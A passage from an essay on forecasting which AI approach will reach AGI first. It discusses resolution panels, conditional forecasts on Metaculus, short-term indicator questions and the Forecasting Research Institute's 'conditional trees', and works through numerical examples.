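A panel chosen in advance would have to decide the answers, because no formula can determine where most of a system's ability came from. *Long list of AI questions* suggests such "resolution councils" for questions that need judgement. The panel might also need access to a lab's private records, so it should be allowed to give no verdict on the route.

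Forecasters can then check these answers against a direct forecast of the winner. Suppose they give LLMs a 60% chance of leading to AGI, and give newcomers a 5% chance of winning if LLMs do and a 35% chance if something else does. Newcomers' overall chance should then be 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.35, or 17%. If the same forecasters give "Other", which includes newcomers, 10% when asked directly, at least one of their answers is wrong, and they can find out which before anyone builds AGI.

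Metaculus already has a suitable format. In one example, 15 people on Metaculus forecast that AGI would arrive in May 2030 if three AI labs limited their systems' capabilities before 2026, and in April 2028 if they didn't. The labs didn't limit them, so Metaculus cancelled the first forecast without scoring it.

The main weakness of this format is that some forecasts are cancelled and never scored. If LLMs reach human-level AI first, nobody will score the odds for world models or brain-like algorithms, so forecasters have little reason to work hard on them, even though they are the odds a sceptic of LLMs most depends on.

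Questions that resolve within a year or two could partly make up for this. For example, Good Judgment Open's question about the LMArena ranking was due to close after one year. A more useful question would be whether a company outside the large labs will be the first to show an AI that learns a job over several months as well as a new employee does. A follow-up could be how many months a large lab then takes to match it. Several questions like this, on different methods, would build a record of how well forecasters predict absorption.

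The best short-term questions are those whose answers would change the long-term odds most. According to Manifold's *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double*, the Forecasting Research Institute has developed a method for finding them, called "conditional trees". The institute used it to find which questions AI experts considered the best indicators of catastrophic risk.

As an invented example of how it could apply here, suppose a forecaster gives newcomers a 15% chance of reaching AGI first. The forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a startup will be the first to demonstrate learning on the job by the deadline if a newcomer eventually wins, and a 10% chance if not. If a startup does it first by then, the newcomers' chance rises to 47%. Otherwise, it falls to 9%. Another change at the top of a chatbot ranking would barely affect the forecast.
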